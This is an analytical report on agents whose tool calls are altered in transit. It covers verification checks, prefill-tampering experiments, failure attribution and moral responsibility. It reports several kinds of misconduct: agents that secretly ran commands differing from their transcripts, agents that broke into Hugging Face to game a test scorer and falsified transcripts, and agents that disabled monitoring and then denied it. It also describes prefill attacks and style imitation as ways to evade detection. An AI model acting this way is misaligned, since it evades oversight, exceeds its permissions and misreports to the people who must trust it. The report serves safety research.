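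An added check may not reduce incorrect claims from a model that is already cautious. Wang tested three models on tasks where a tool's final report could be wrong, with and without a way to verify the outcome. Verification reduced incorrect final claims by 48 percentage points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 35 points for Qwen 3.7 Plus. It made no difference for GPT-5.6 Sol, which already worded its reports carefully enough to avoid these errors. Careful wording doesn't fully replace a check, though, because if the payment agent truthfully reports that it doesn't know whether the caterer received the money, someone else still has to find out.

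### Reporting a difference without correcting it

An agent can't repair some errors. Yang and colleagues, for example, found that showing two models how the path had changed their commands didn't help them complete more tasks. Detecting such an error is still useful because the agent can stop before building on it and alert someone who can fix it.

Kaynar and colleagues found that the ability to repair varies greatly between models. In one test, when they let agents change the permissions of files the agents could not read, DeepSeek-V4's share of correct answers rose from 9.7 to 81.9 percent, while that of Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, rose from 0 to 4.2 percent. The missing permission was a fault the researchers had planted, but in an office someone may have removed it to keep the agent out.

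An agent that corrects every deviation would undo deliberate human overrides. If a manager corrected a £500 payment to £50, for example, the agent would find its postcondition false and send the other £450. It would do this even if it had never learned an incentive to avoid overrides.

The agent should therefore report more kinds of difference than it has permission to correct. One possible policy is:

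| What the check finds | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| No reply and no effect, and the tool accepts unique keys | Resend with the same key |
| No reply and no effect, but resending could cause a duplicate | Ask before resending |
| A different effect, with a record that a supervisor changed the action | Accept the change and continue |
| A different effect with no explanation | Stop, and report the intended and actual effects |
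| Still unknown after several enquiries | Report that the outcome is unknown |

This policy works only if supervisors' changes leave a record that the agent can read and an attacker cannot forge. Developers also need to score agents on whether they follow it. Wang records separately whether the agent reached the requested state and whether it behaved correctly. If someone withdraws the agent's authorisation halfway through a task and the agent stops, Wang counts its behaviour as correct even though the task is unfinished.

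A report should leave the original error visible. In another experiment by Pakhomov and colleagues, a second model took over a task after an agent had stored a wrong value. The second model got 51 percent of the next items right when it received a note with no information, and 66 percent when the note gave the correct value. When the researchers instead left the wrong value in place but rewrote the history as if the agent had stored the correct one, the share it got right fell from 50 to 44 percent.

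### Checks before the action

A harness can also check a command before running it, which is attractive when the effect would be hard to undo. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) built such a check for shell commands. It tests whether the command follows the shell's grammar, whether the program exists and whether the program's documentation lists the options used. On 9,930 commands, it caught 95.8 percent of the invalid ones and wrongly flagged 10.0 percent of the valid ones. Ignoring one ambiguous type of option lowered the false alarm rate to 7.0 percent without missing any more invalid commands.

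Most commands in ordinary use are probably valid, so a false alarm rate of 7 percent can produce more false alarms than correct ones. If 50 of an agent's 1,000 commands are invalid, the check catches 48 of them but also flags about 67 valid ones. Althoubi suggests blocking only commands that fail the grammar test or the test of whether the program exists. These two tests caught half the errors and raised no false alarms. The harness would only warn about an unfamiliar option.

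An agent can build a check into some actions. If an agent tells an editor to replace lines 40 to 52, but someone has added a line above them since the agent read the file, the editor replaces the wrong lines. In Althoubi's tests, a one-line shift caused 99.1 percent of such edits to damage the file silently. Edits that quoted the exact passage to be replaced never caused silent damage, provided that the editor refused ambiguous matches. If the passage had changed, the edit failed with an error, and the agent could read the file again.

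Checks of this kind rely on the rest of the path being faithful. The commit command from the Git case, for example, would pass. They also cannot show whether a valid command is the one the user wanted.

### When a check is worth its cost

A check on an action's effect pays for itself if

p·d·L > c + (1 − p)·f·F

where p is the probability that the action went wrong silently, d is the probability that the check detects this, and L is the loss that detection prevents. On the other side, c is the cost of the check, f is the probability of a false alarm when nothing is wrong, and F is the cost of a false alarm.

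Suppose 1 percent of £50 payments go wrong silently, an enquiry detects 90 percent of these, and each detection saves the full £50. Each enquiry saves an average of 0.01 × 0.9 × £50 = 45p. If it costs 2p, and 1 percent of sound payments cause a false alarm that wastes £5 of someone's time, the total cost is about 7p, so the agent should check. When an agent lists the files in a folder, a separate check is rarely worthwhile, because little is at stake and the agent can easily list them again.

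The value of d depends on how independent the evidence is. If the enquiry goes through the relay that altered the payment, d may be zero, in which case even a free check is worthless. An agent with a limited budget may do better with one enquiry over a separate connection than with ten over the original one.

Whether an action can be undone affects L and the best time to check. If the agent can undo an action, it can check afterwards, perhaps once every ten steps. If it can't, a later check only prevents further losses. The money in the thief's account is probably gone by the time the agent reads the bank statement, so L may be far below £50. Where the bank allows it, it is better for the agent to prepare the payment, read the prepared version back over a separate connection, and release it only if the amount and account number are right.

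## Can a language model tell that an action was not its own?

Checking an action's effect can show that something went wrong, but not whether the agent or the execution path was at fault. An agent that could recognise its own actions would have a way to find out. People seem to recognise their own movements fairly well, but are surprisingly bad at recognising some of their own choices.

### People and the choices they didn't make

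Many neuroscientists think that when the brain sends a command to the muscles, it keeps a copy and uses it to predict how the movement will feel. The movement seems to be the person's own if the feeling matches the prediction, and may seem to have another cause if it doesn't. In this "comparator" account, the brain checks its prediction against the feeling much as an engineer computes a residual for a motor. The account would explain why people find it hard to tickle themselves, since the brain has already predicted the touch.

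In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues reported a failure of this kind of recognition that they called choice blindness. They asked participants which of two faces was more attractive, then asked them to explain the choice. In some trials the experimenter swapped the pictures by sleight of hand, so participants were looking at the face they had rejected. Participants reported the swap in only 13 percent of these trials, according to *Restoring sight in choice blindness*. In most of the others, they gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. According to *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, these reasons did not differ significantly from reasons for real choices in features such as certainty and emotion.

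People may notice more than they report at the time. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* describes a repeat of the experiment in Singapore, in which 32 participants each saw five swaps. They reported 16.9 percent of the swaps immediately and never reported one that hadn't happened. Twelve participants reported at least one swap immediately, and another twelve mentioned one when the researchers later asked about any problems, for a total of 75 percent of participants. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, detection among adolescents was about 10 percent at the time and 55 to 58 percent afterwards. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* also reports evidence from pupil measurements that people detect some swaps covertly.

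### Two ways to recognise foreign text

Some providers let a developer write the beginning of a model's turn, called a prefill, and the model continues from there. Developers use prefills to set the format of an answer, and attackers use them to start a model on an answer it would normally refuse. On later turns, the model reads the prefill as part of what it has written.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) describes two ways a model could recognise such text. It could reread the conversation and work out what it would have said, or it could consult its activations, the numbers it computed while processing earlier text. The activations from just before the answer contain a prediction of what the model is about to write, so comparing them with the answer would resemble the brain's comparison of predicted and felt movement. Intermediate methods are also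 possible.

Neither method relies on a memory of having written the text. If the payment agent's turn contains "500" where "50" was far more likely, either sampling drew the unlikely number or someone inserted it. The model's activations depend only on the text it processes, so they are the same in both cases, and questioning the model later cannot reveal which happened. The model can only judge how likely it was to write "500". It will therefore tend to deny writing its own unlikely errors and to accept as its own any insertions that it could easily have written.

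### Inserting an intention along with the word

Lindsey tested whether Anthropic's Claude models consult their earlier activations. Each model read a sentence and had to say the first word that came to mind, but Lindsey prefilled its answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". Lindsey then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" The models typically replied that it was an accident.

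Lindsey then repeated the conversation while adding a representation of "bread" to the model's activations before the prefilled word. To get it, he recorded the model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. With the representation added, Claude Opus 4.1 said it had intended the word and invented an explanation for why it had come to mind, much as people defend a face they didn't choose.

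In the full test, Lindsey used 50 random pairs of sentences and words, and had another model judge whether each reply claimed the word as intended. Adding the representation only after the prefill, during the follow-up question, did not have a similar effect. This suggests the model was checking its state from before the answer, and wasn't simply more willing to accept any word whose representation had been added. Lindsey also checked that the model could still repeat the original sentence, so the added representation had not overwritten what it read.

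Of the nine released Claude models in the study, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 showed the largest effect, and many others showed a smaller one. Lindsey cautions that such abilities are unreliable and depend on context. The study used only one or a few prompts for each experiment, and models never encounter inserted activations in normal use. In the same experiment, changing the model's stored prediction was enough to make it claim a word that someone else had chosen, which shows that a check can look accurate and still fail.

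Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found a similar effect in Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weights model. For example, they asked it to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, prefilled its answer with "Haggis is", and then asked whether the start of the answer had been prefilled. In the five subject areas where the model reliably detected short prefills, they replaced its stored activations for the user's message with those from a request to describe the prefilled item, such as haggis. The probability of the model reporting a prefill fell from between 56 and 99 percent to below 1 percent in four areas and 16 percent in the fifth.

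Conversely, when the model had chosen its own topic, swapping in activations from a request about a different topic could make it report a prefill that hadn't happened. The swap worked even after the answer was complete, so the model seems to make the comparison only when it has to say whether the answer was prefilled. But the activations for the user's message also represent the question itself, so after the swap the model may just have compared its answer with a different question. This experiment is therefore weaker evidence than Lindsey's that models consult an earlier intention.

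*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) questions whether such results show introspection. It argues that a model may be matching surface cues, and that behaviour alone cannot establish strong claims about introspection. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found evidence for a limited ability to introspect. Lederman and Mahowald inserted representations of concepts into two large open models and asked whether the models detected an injected thought. The models often detected that something was unusual but couldn't identify the concept. One of them, Qwen3-235B, made 4,733 wrong guesses, about three-quarters of which were "apple". An agent with this ability might notice that something had changed its action and still give a false account of the change.

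### Detecting a prefilled preference

*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), a study involving the UK AI Security Institute, tested recognition without altering activations. The researchers started with 1,527 harmless questions, such as whether the model preferred indie games or blockbusters. They asked each question in seven phrasings and kept only the questions a model answered the same way every time, which left 652 for Claude Opus 4.5.

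They then inserted text arguing for the option the model normally rejected. After the model continued from that text, they asked whether someone had tampered with any of its earlier content, and required an immediate answer of "me" or "not me". Opus 4.5 never said "not me" about an answer that nobody had altered.

| Inserted text | Detected by Opus 4.5 | Detected when the text imitated its own answers |
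|---|---|---|
| The start of its reasoning | 34% | 6% |
| The opening of its answer | 35% | 0% |
| A complete earlier answer | 9% | 0% |

The study reports the results as balanced accuracy, the average of the share of altered answers that the model disowns and the share of unaltered answers that it claims:

balanced accuracy = ½ (0.35 + 1.00) = 0.675, or about 68 percent

Opus 4.5 scored 68 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing or always answering "me". It made no errors on its own answers but missed about two-thirds of the insertions. Its "not me" is therefore strong evidence of tampering, while its "me" is only weak evidence against it. If someone altered 100 of 200 answers, the model would answer "not me" for 35 and "me" for 165, and 65 of those 165 (39 percent) would be altered.

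Detection depends heavily on how the researchers ask. Under the strongest prompting they tried, Opus 4.5 detected 95 percent of insertions into its reasoning. Letting it reason before answering, or explaining how prefills work, improved its accuracy, while asking without mentioning tampering lowered it. The 9 to 35 percent range comes from one abrupt question, so it isn't a ceiling on the model's ability.

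The last column of the table shows that detection relied heavily on style. Opus 4.5 had written the inserted text, on instructions to argue for a given option. When it also had five of its usual answers to imitate, detection almost disappeared. When other models reworded the text in their own styles, the odds of detection rose almost fivefold. For insertions into its reasoning, 97 percent of Opus 4.5's explanations cited an unusual structure, mainly a visible marker for the start of reasoning that it rarely writes when answering casual questions. An attacker who can copy a model's style may therefore escape notice even if the content is unlike what the model would write.

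Models also often reject inserted text without identifying it as foreign. When a complete answer was inserted, Opus 4.5 returned to its usual preference without disowning that answer in 28 percent of cases. On questions about morality and power-seeking, it moved away from the inserted reasoning 87 percent of the time, but its balanced accuracy at detecting the insertion was only 53 percent. It tended to describe the inserted text as its own mistake, such as overthinking. So an observer who sees an agent correct itself can't infer that the agent detected tampering.

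### Claiming successes and disowning failures

Wang and colleagues also showed models complete records of agents repairing software and asked each model whether it had done the work. GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini models were more likely to claim successful repairs than failed ones, a pattern the researchers call success bias. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed a successful repair by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and said it remembered the whole thinking process.

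A model can appear to recognise its own work when it is only biased towards claiming successes. Suppose a model claims all successful work and disowns all failed work, whoever did it. If it succeeds at 80 percent of its own tasks and the other agents succeed at 40 percent of theirs, it will claim 80 percent of its own work and disown 60 percent of theirs. Its balanced accuracy will be 70 percent, even though it judged only by success. A fair test has to compare the model's work with other agents' work that had the same outcome.

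For an agent whose commands may change before they are executed, this bias matters most after a failure, when someone is likely to ask whether the agent was responsible. A model with success bias is then more likely to answer that the work wasn't its own, whether or not anything altered it. Other models err differently. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 disowned almost all the repair records, including most of its own successful ones.

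Features of the test software can also reveal the answer. The program that reloaded the records added tags to some messages, but its display didn't show the tags to human readers. Opus 4.5 sometimes cited the tags as evidence that the messages weren't its own, and removing the tags changed its answers on chat records by 24 percentage points.

Wang and colleagues gave 14 models the same 198 conversations, in which one of the assistant's messages had been either replaced or left alone. Opus 4.6 did best. For a random pair of one replaced and one original message, it had about an 80 percent chance of rating the replaced one as more suspicious. GPT-4o-mini, an older model, did worse than chance. But when the researchers only asked the models to continue the conversations, every model mentioned tampering in less than 1 percent of its replies. Models released later in 2026 may do better, but these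 results suggest that an agent is unlikely to report a change to its own turn unless asked.

### Disowning harmful answers

Most of the results so far come from harmless text. But in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) studied prefills that led ten open-weight models to answer harmful requests, then asked Lindsey's question about whether the answer was an accident. When the prefill had changed whether a model refused, the models claimed to have intended the answer 25.3 percent of the time on average. Qwen3-14B was the best at telling the difference, claiming about 87 percent of its own answers and 13 percent of the prefilled ones. Models with 3 or 4 billion parameters showed little difference or claimed the prefilled answers more often than their own.

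Much of this apparent recognition seems to be a reaction to harmful content. When Nguyen and colleagues removed an internal signal that makes models refuse harmful requests from six models, the difference between the two claim rates nearly disappeared. Removing a random signal also reduced the difference in some models, so refusal isn't the whole explanation. With harmless prefills, the Qwen models claimed inserted answers about as often as their own, while the Gemma models still told them apart. A payment of £500 to the wrong account contains nothing a model would refuse to write, so a model that relies on harmfulness would probably not disown it.

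The wording of the question also matters. When Nguyen and colleagues asked whether anyone had tampered with the response, the larger Qwen models almost always said no, even for prefilled answers they had called accidents. Training the models to better judge whether a response was an accident did not improve their answers about tampering. It also made most of them more likely to continue a harmful prefill, so training an agent to report tampering could make it easier to exploit.

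### Changing words while the model writes

In these prefill experiments, the researchers ask the model about an altered turn afterwards. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) instead changed the text while the model was writing it. Each time one of 19 open-weight models wrote "the", software replaced it with another word, such as "scarf" or "canoe", and the model continued from the altered text.

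The models remarked on the odd word in 1 to 46 percent of their replies, depending on the model. But no model said in more than 1.3 percent of its replies that a word had been replaced, and the overall rate was below 0.1 percent. The models instead blamed a typo, a joke or an error in the user's question. After the word "Rowboat" appeared in its answer, one model apologised and explained what it had meant to say.

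The text that followed a replacement was also harder for all 19 models to predict than their normal answers. Cetoli describes this as the models registering the interference internally. The result resembles the pupil measurements in choice blindness, but it is weak evidence that the models recognised tampering, because a strange word makes text harder to predict whoever wrote it. Accurate reports were also difficult because the software replaced "the" in the models' comments too, and most replies became repetitive or incoherent.

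### Changes the model never sees

In all these experiments, the model can read the altered text, but it often can't when the change happens during execution. In the Git case, the harness records the model's command with its quotation marks before PowerShell removes them. The model did write the recorded command, so even perfect recognition of its own text would not reveal the change.

What the model can recognise depends on which version of the call returns to it.

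| What happens to the call | What the model reads next | Could it recognise the change? |
|---|---|---|
| A relay alters it before the harness records it | The altered call | Perhaps, as with a prefill |
| A relay alters it, then restores the original in the next request | The original call | No |
| A supervisor edits it, and the record keeps only the edited version | The edited call | Perhaps |
| The shell changes it after the harness records it | The original call | No |

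Even in the first and third cases, the experiments give little reason to expect a model to notice that an action was not its own. A changed account number doesn't alter the style of a tool call, and perhaps nobody will ask the model whether the call is its own. A provider could detect the first case more reliably by storing each response and comparing it with the version that comes back in the next request.

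The second and fourth cases need evidence from further along the path, such as the message Git stored or the account that received the money. A mismatch there shows that the effect was wrong, and the model's intact record of its call helps locate the fault. If the recorded command was correct for the shell that received it, the agent has reason to suspect the path before rewriting the command or apologising for an error it didn't make.

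## Telling a bad intention from a bad outcome

Suppose the payment agent's £50 ends up in a thief's account instead of the caterer's. The execution path may have changed the account number. The agent may have made an honest mistake, such as copying the number from a forged invoice. Or it may have known that the account wasn't the caterer's and paid the money into it anyway.

An agent can also intend harm and fail to cause it. If it tries to pay the thief but a safety filter blocks the transfer, nobody loses money and nobody is likely to investigate.

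| What happened | Call the agent issued | Call the bank received | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The path changed the action | £50 to the caterer | £50 to the thief | The thief has £50 |
| The agent made a mistake | £50 to the thief | £50 to the thief | The thief has £50 |
| The agent meant it | £50 to the thief | £50 to the thief | The thief has £50 |
| The agent meant it, but a filter blocked it | £50 to the thief | None | Nobody loses money |

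To find out whether the path changed the action, an investigator needs records that show both the call the agent issued and the call that was received. Comparing the two gives the same result whether the agent made a mistake or had a bad intention, so telling those apart requires evidence about the agent.

### Records of the path

A complete record would contain the issued call, what each hop received, and what changed as a result. An ordinary transcript contains only the call and the reply, because the harness that writes it handles only those. The shell doesn't send back a copy of the arguments it passed on, and the program doesn't report how it parsed them. If a relay altered the call before the harness recorded it, the transcript lacks even the issued call, and the provider would have to supply its own copy.

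A reply can also look right when something harmful has happened. Xu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *SINGED*, consider a program that correctly removes personal details from a document but also sends the original to a stranger. They prove that if a harmful run and a harmless one return the same correct output, a judge who sees only the request, the input and the output must treat them alike. If the two kinds of run are equally common, no such judge, however capable, can do better than guess. The same reasoning applies to a transcript when a silent change does not affect the reply.

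Loud failures leave more to work with. Yang and colleagues sort them as follows:

1. They give the agent's text to the interpreter that was meant to receive it, with execution switched off. If the text isn't valid, the agent made the error.
2. If the text is valid, they send it along the original path to a witness, which reports what arrived without running it. If the meaning has changed, the path is to blame. The path is also to blame if the error message points to a line beyond the end of the agent's text, because the harness must have added that line.
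3. If the text is valid, arrives intact and starts a further interpreter, they place the failure inside that interpreter.

To test this procedure, two people labelled 117 loud failures from the developers' real sessions without seeing its verdicts. They agreed on 102, and the path had caused 56 of those. In a few cases, evidence from running the commands replaced their label. Yang and colleagues gave the same failures to language-model judges that read only the transcripts.

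| Method | Path-caused failures found (of 56) | Other failures wrongly blamed on the path (of 46) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge reads the whole transcript at once | 0 | 0 |
| Judge reads it step by step | 29 | 20 |
| Judge narrows it down by halves | 25 | 20 |
| Sent and received text compared character by character | 13 | 5 |
| Full procedure | 54 | 1 |

The judge that read the whole transcript at once attributed 97 of the 102 failures to the model and none to the path. The step-by-step judge attributed failures to the path almost as often when the path was not at fault (43 percent of cases) as when it was (52 percent). All three judges used Qwen2.5-72B, an older model. A stronger model might notice that a rejected command had been valid, but it still couldn't see what the hop received.

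These numbers don't show what share of failures the path causes in practice. Yang and colleagues sampled separately from the failures under each of their procedure's verdicts, so the sampling partly determined the 56 in 102. The 54 in 56 and the 1 in 46 could also shift with a different mix of failures. It is safer to say that when the procedure attributed a failure to the path, it was right 54 times out of 55. The test covered only failures with an error message. In a separate test on 115 pairs of sent and received text, the procedure's verdict on whether the action had changed matched the human label every time.

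### Replay with one hop repaired

A change on the path may not have caused the harm. To find out, an investigator can restore a copy of the original state, repeat the agent's recorded actions exactly, and repair only the suspect hop. Because the agent's actions are fixed, any improvement must come from the repair. Yang and colleagues tested their repair tool this way, and it rescued only runs in which a call had changed.

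Replay can also separate the causes of a bad outcome. In the original payment example, the agent issued a £500 transfer to the caterer's closed account, and the relay redirected it to a thief. If we replay the payment with an honest relay, the thief gets nothing, so the relay caused the theft. But the caterer still doesn't get paid, because the agent took the account number from an old invoice.

If the harm remains, the replay rules out only the hop the investigator repaired. The replay method in QuoteBench, the earlier set of shell tasks, sends each command through a temporary file. This prevents damage when the shell starts, but not when the shell launches the next program. Yang and colleagues applied the method to the 137 failures they had traced to the path. It identified all 20 failures caused by the shell's start-up, none of the 48 caused by the launch of the next program, and 31 of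 the 69 on a path with both faults. Overall, it missed 63 percent of the failures.

A successful retry doesn't show that the agent caused the original failure. A method called Causal Agent Replay restarts a run from each of the agent's steps and lets the model continue afresh, eight times per step. At least one new attempt succeeded in 29 of the 53 failures where no call had been changed, but also in 12 of the 67 where one had. In those 12, the agent may have written a command that avoided the fault.

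Even a proven divergence doesn't always clear the agent, because the agent may have tampered with its own path. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined about 1,300 transcripts from OpenAI agents for its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In at least 96 of them, the transcript showed one command but the agent had arranged for a different one to run. Comparing the recorded and executed commands would correctly reveal a divergence, but blaming the path would be wrong, so the investigator also has to find out who altered the hop. All the cases METR found were small, easily spotted tests, and the agents' preparations were visible in the transcripts.

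### How little clearing the path proves about intent

Suppose, using invented base rates, that of 100 harmful outcomes, the path caused 25, honest mistakes caused 65, and the agent intended 10. An investigator checks every case with a test that has the error rates from the sample above. The test detects 54 of every 56 path-caused failures and wrongly attributes 1 of every 46 other cases to the path.

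| True cause | All cases | Test blames the path | Test clears the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path | 25 | 24.1 | 0.9 |
| Mistake | 65 | 1.4 | 63.6 |
| Intent | 10 | 0.2 | 9.8 |
| Total | 100 | 25.7 | 74.3 |

Among the cases where the test clears the path, the share of intended harm is

9.8 / 74.3 ≈ 13 percent

Bad intentions made up 10 percent of cases before the test, and finding that nothing altered the command has barely changed that share. A perfect test would raise it only to 10 in 75, or 13.3 percent. The share of mistakes has risen to 86 percent. An investigator who concludes that the agent must have meant harm because nothing altered its command would be wrong about six times in seven.

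To raise the probability of intended harm to 50 percent, the investigator needs further evidence that is 6.6 times as likely to appear if the agent meant harm as if it didn't. To reach 90 percent, the evidence has to be about 59 times as likely. These thresholds depend on the base rate of intended harm by AI agents, and nobody has a good estimate of that rate.

### Repeated trials

Running the same agent on the same task many times can provide further evidence. If it pays the thief in two runs out of 100, the original payment was probably a slip in sampling. If it pays the thief every time, the cause is stable, but it could be either a forged invoice or a bad intention.

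An investigator learns more by changing the task than by repeating it. If the investigator removes the forged invoice and the agent starts paying the caterer, the invoice probably misled it. If the agent finds another way to pay the thief, a mistake is much less likely. The investigator can also guarantee an outcome in advance and check whether the agent still acts, as in the tests of intention on GPT-4.

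Xu and colleagues designed their experiment to measure safety, but it also shows how a change of this kind can separate carelessness from intent. Agents chose between three programs that all produced the correct output, one of which also did something forbidden. When the harmful program was first in the list, agents ran it in 27 of 60 trials. When it was second or third, they never ran it, although a replication had one such case. An agent that wanted the forbidden effect would have had no reason to choose by list order, so the pattern suggests that agents often settled on the first program without looking further. When agents had to compare all three programs, they stopped choosing the harmful one if the forbidden step was visible in its main file.

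Repeated trials can also expose an intention that the agent failed to carry out the first time, since the investigator can remove the obstacle in a safe copy of the environment. The investigator needs access to the same model, however, and an agent that recognises the test may behave well until it is over, much as the evolution-strategy agents learned to do in their supervisor's simulation.

### Stated reasoning, self-reports and internal measurements

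Many models write out reasoning before they act, and an investigator can search it for a motive. A sentence such as "this isn't the caterer's account, but nobody will check" would be strong evidence of a bad intention. How much the absence of such a sentence proves depends on how often an agent with a bad motive would write that motive down.

Suppose the path is clear, so the chance of intent is 13 percent, and an honest agent never writes such a sentence. If an agent that means harm writes one 80 percent of the time, finding none lowers the chance of intent to 3 percent. If it writes one only 30 percent of the time, finding none lowers the chance to just under 10 percent. Innocent-looking reasoning is therefore weak evidence of innocence when an agent that means harm would usually produce it too.

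Models seem to be moving in this direction. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. According to The Stack, a technology news site, OpenAI found that its GPT-6 Astra model wrote less incriminating reasoning when it misbehaved, and more often wrote almost none. OpenAI linked the shift to the model's growing ability to do tasks without first putting them into words.

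An investigator could also ask the agent what it meant to do. But models are unreliable at recognising their own actions, some are more likely to claim successes than failures, and their answers vary with the wording of the question. Neither a denial nor a confession should count for much without other evidence. An agent's answer is more useful when the investigator can check it, for example if the agent names the invoice it took the account number from.

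Internal measurements could in principle provide evidence of an agent's intention without relying on what it writes. A provider can run the recorded text through the same model again and examine its activations at the point where it wrote the account number. If the activations represented the account as belonging to a thief, an honest mistake would be less likely. That wouldn't prove bad intent, because an agent can also represent a theft while trying to prevent one. Researchers would also have to calibrate the measurement on cases where they already know the motive. They could train models to have a known bad motive, but a measurement that works on those models may not work on one that acquired its motive by accident.

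### METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents chose these actions themselves, and The Decoder wrote at the time that they did it to steal solutions to the test. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' unedited reasoning and reached a somewhat different conclusion.

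Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they were looking for another way to get a passing score. The investigators had an AI system tag the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, allowing several motives per agent. The system found that 97 wanted information about the program that scored the test or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or records of other attempts, 66 wanted shared infrastructure or passwords, and 21 wanted to help other agents. It judged that the main motive was understanding the scorer for about 60 percent of the agents and finding solutions or other attempts for about 30 percent, but METR notes that these two motives were often hard to tell apart.

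The agents' reasoning is fairly strong evidence against one kind of honest mistake, that they thought they had permission. In a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts, they often wrote that their actions were outside their task. METR found no case in which an agent had concluded that the attack was part of it. Under the formal definitions of intention, the agents intended to learn about the scorer and used the attack as a means, while the harm to Hugging Face was mostly an unintended side effect. "Intent" in the base-rate example therefore covers motives that call for different remedies.

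The inquiry also found intentions that had little effect. At least a fifth of the agents showed clear interest in falsifying their own transcripts because they believed the scorer would read them. About 7 percent falsified them, and the scorer in OpenAI's set-up didn't read transcripts. An investigator who looked only for falsified transcripts would have missed most of the agents that wanted to falsify them.

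The evidence about motives has several weaknesses. The investigators didn't have time to check the tags carefully. GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced the tags, was also the model behind about 5 percent of the agents under investigation, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, its summary didn't make clear that an agent's disguised change to Hugging Face's code was malicious. METR could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had misled the investigators deliberately.

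The investigators also could not question or rerun the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it, so their findings about motive depend mostly on what the agents wrote at the time. One OpenAI researcher noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, so some may have treated assignments from other agents as instructions. The agreed scope of the investigation excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

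### Two agents that weakened their monitoring

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its coding agents had weakened the systems that watch for misbehaviour (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). On October 3, an agent repairing software switched off automatic alerts to the security team. Someone had earlier told it not to send messages while it searched a chat history, and it treated that instruction as a reason to suppress the alerts. In a case discovered on October 6, an agent moving a program removed the program's monitor to match a reference version, then told the user it had not done so.

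In both cases, the agent had considered whether it should keep the monitoring and had taken a routine instruction as permission to weaken it. This makes an accidental deletion unlikely, but it doesn't show whether the agent sincerely misread its instructions or was looking for an excuse. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI had not decided whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or tended to evade monitoring. OpenAI suggested that the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence, but acknowledged that it had no satisfying explanation.

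An agent with nothing to hide has less reason to lie, but agents also often make false claims about ordinary work, such as reporting that a failed task succeeded. The false denial is therefore good evidence of a wish to evade monitoring only if agents are more likely to falsely deny removing a monitor than removing something unimportant.

OpenAI could test this by giving copies of the agent the same job with different components missing from the reference version. In some runs the missing component would be a monitor, and in others a harmless piece of code of similar size. If the agents removed both components and made false statements about them equally often, the problem would probably be careless work and reporting. If they did either more often with the monitor, evasion would be the better explanation. According to ABC News, OpenAI is developing evaluations of whether its models tend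 to evade monitoring. The Korea Times reports that OpenAI had also seen several other cases of agents starting software with monitoring switched off. Comparing the instructions in those cases might show whether agents do this only when there is an instruction they could misread.

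## Who is responsible for the altered action

Suppose an investigator has shown that the payment agent issued a correct command and that a relay redirected the £50 to a thief. We can still ask who caused the loss, who is to blame and who has to pay. The relay's operator caused the loss and deserves the blame. But if nobody can find the operator, someone else has to bear the loss, perhaps the manager's company, the caterer or the bank, even if they all acted sensibly.

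In other cases, too, causing a loss, being to blame or having to pay can each occur without the others. A relay with an undetected software fault may cause a loss for which nobody is to blame. A thief whose transfer fails is to blame but has caused no loss. An employer may have to pay for an employee's carelessness.

### Control and luck

Nagel (1979), in *Moral Luck*, finds it intuitively plausible that we cannot morally assess people for what is not their fault, or for what results from factors beyond their control. By this principle, the manager isn't to blame for a change that a relay made secretly. But if the manager overrides the agent's payment to correct it and types £500 instead of £50, the manager is to blame and the agent is not, because the manager controlled the amount.

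People often judge each other by results. Suppose two developers each choose a cheap relay without finding out who runs it. The first relay steals nothing, and the second steals £10,000. Both developers were equally careless, but people will probably blame the second far more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) says that moral luck occurs when we can correctly judge someone even though a significant part of what we judge them for was beyond their control. Bernard Williams, who introduced the term, expected it to sound like an oxymoron.

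Nagel thought we have no satisfactory solution to this problem. If luck doesn't affect blame, the first developer deserves as much blame as the second, but if it does, people can deserve blame for things they couldn't control.

Separating blame from compensation removes part of the difficulty. Only the second developer's employer has lost £10,000, so only that employer has anything to recover. It can reasonably ask for compensation without believing that its developer behaved worse than the first.

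### The responsibility gap

Traditionally, the maker or operator of a machine is responsible for what it does. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argues that this does not hold for machines that learn, because their makers and operators cannot, even in principle, predict how they will behave. According to Matthias, society must either stop using such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept a "responsibility gap" that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

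One reply is that people can be responsible for a risk without predicting the exact accident. A company that lets an agent spend its money can't predict every payment, but it can expect some to go wrong and can limit how large any payment is. Another reply is that the law can require a company to pay for its machine's accidents without finding anyone at fault, although this leaves open who is to blame.

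The gap is also narrower for altered actions than for learned behaviour. Microsoft documents how PowerShell 5.1 handles quotation marks, so a harness developer could have predicted what happened to the commit message in the Git case. Responsibility is hard to assign there because several parties each contributed something that seemed reasonable on its own.

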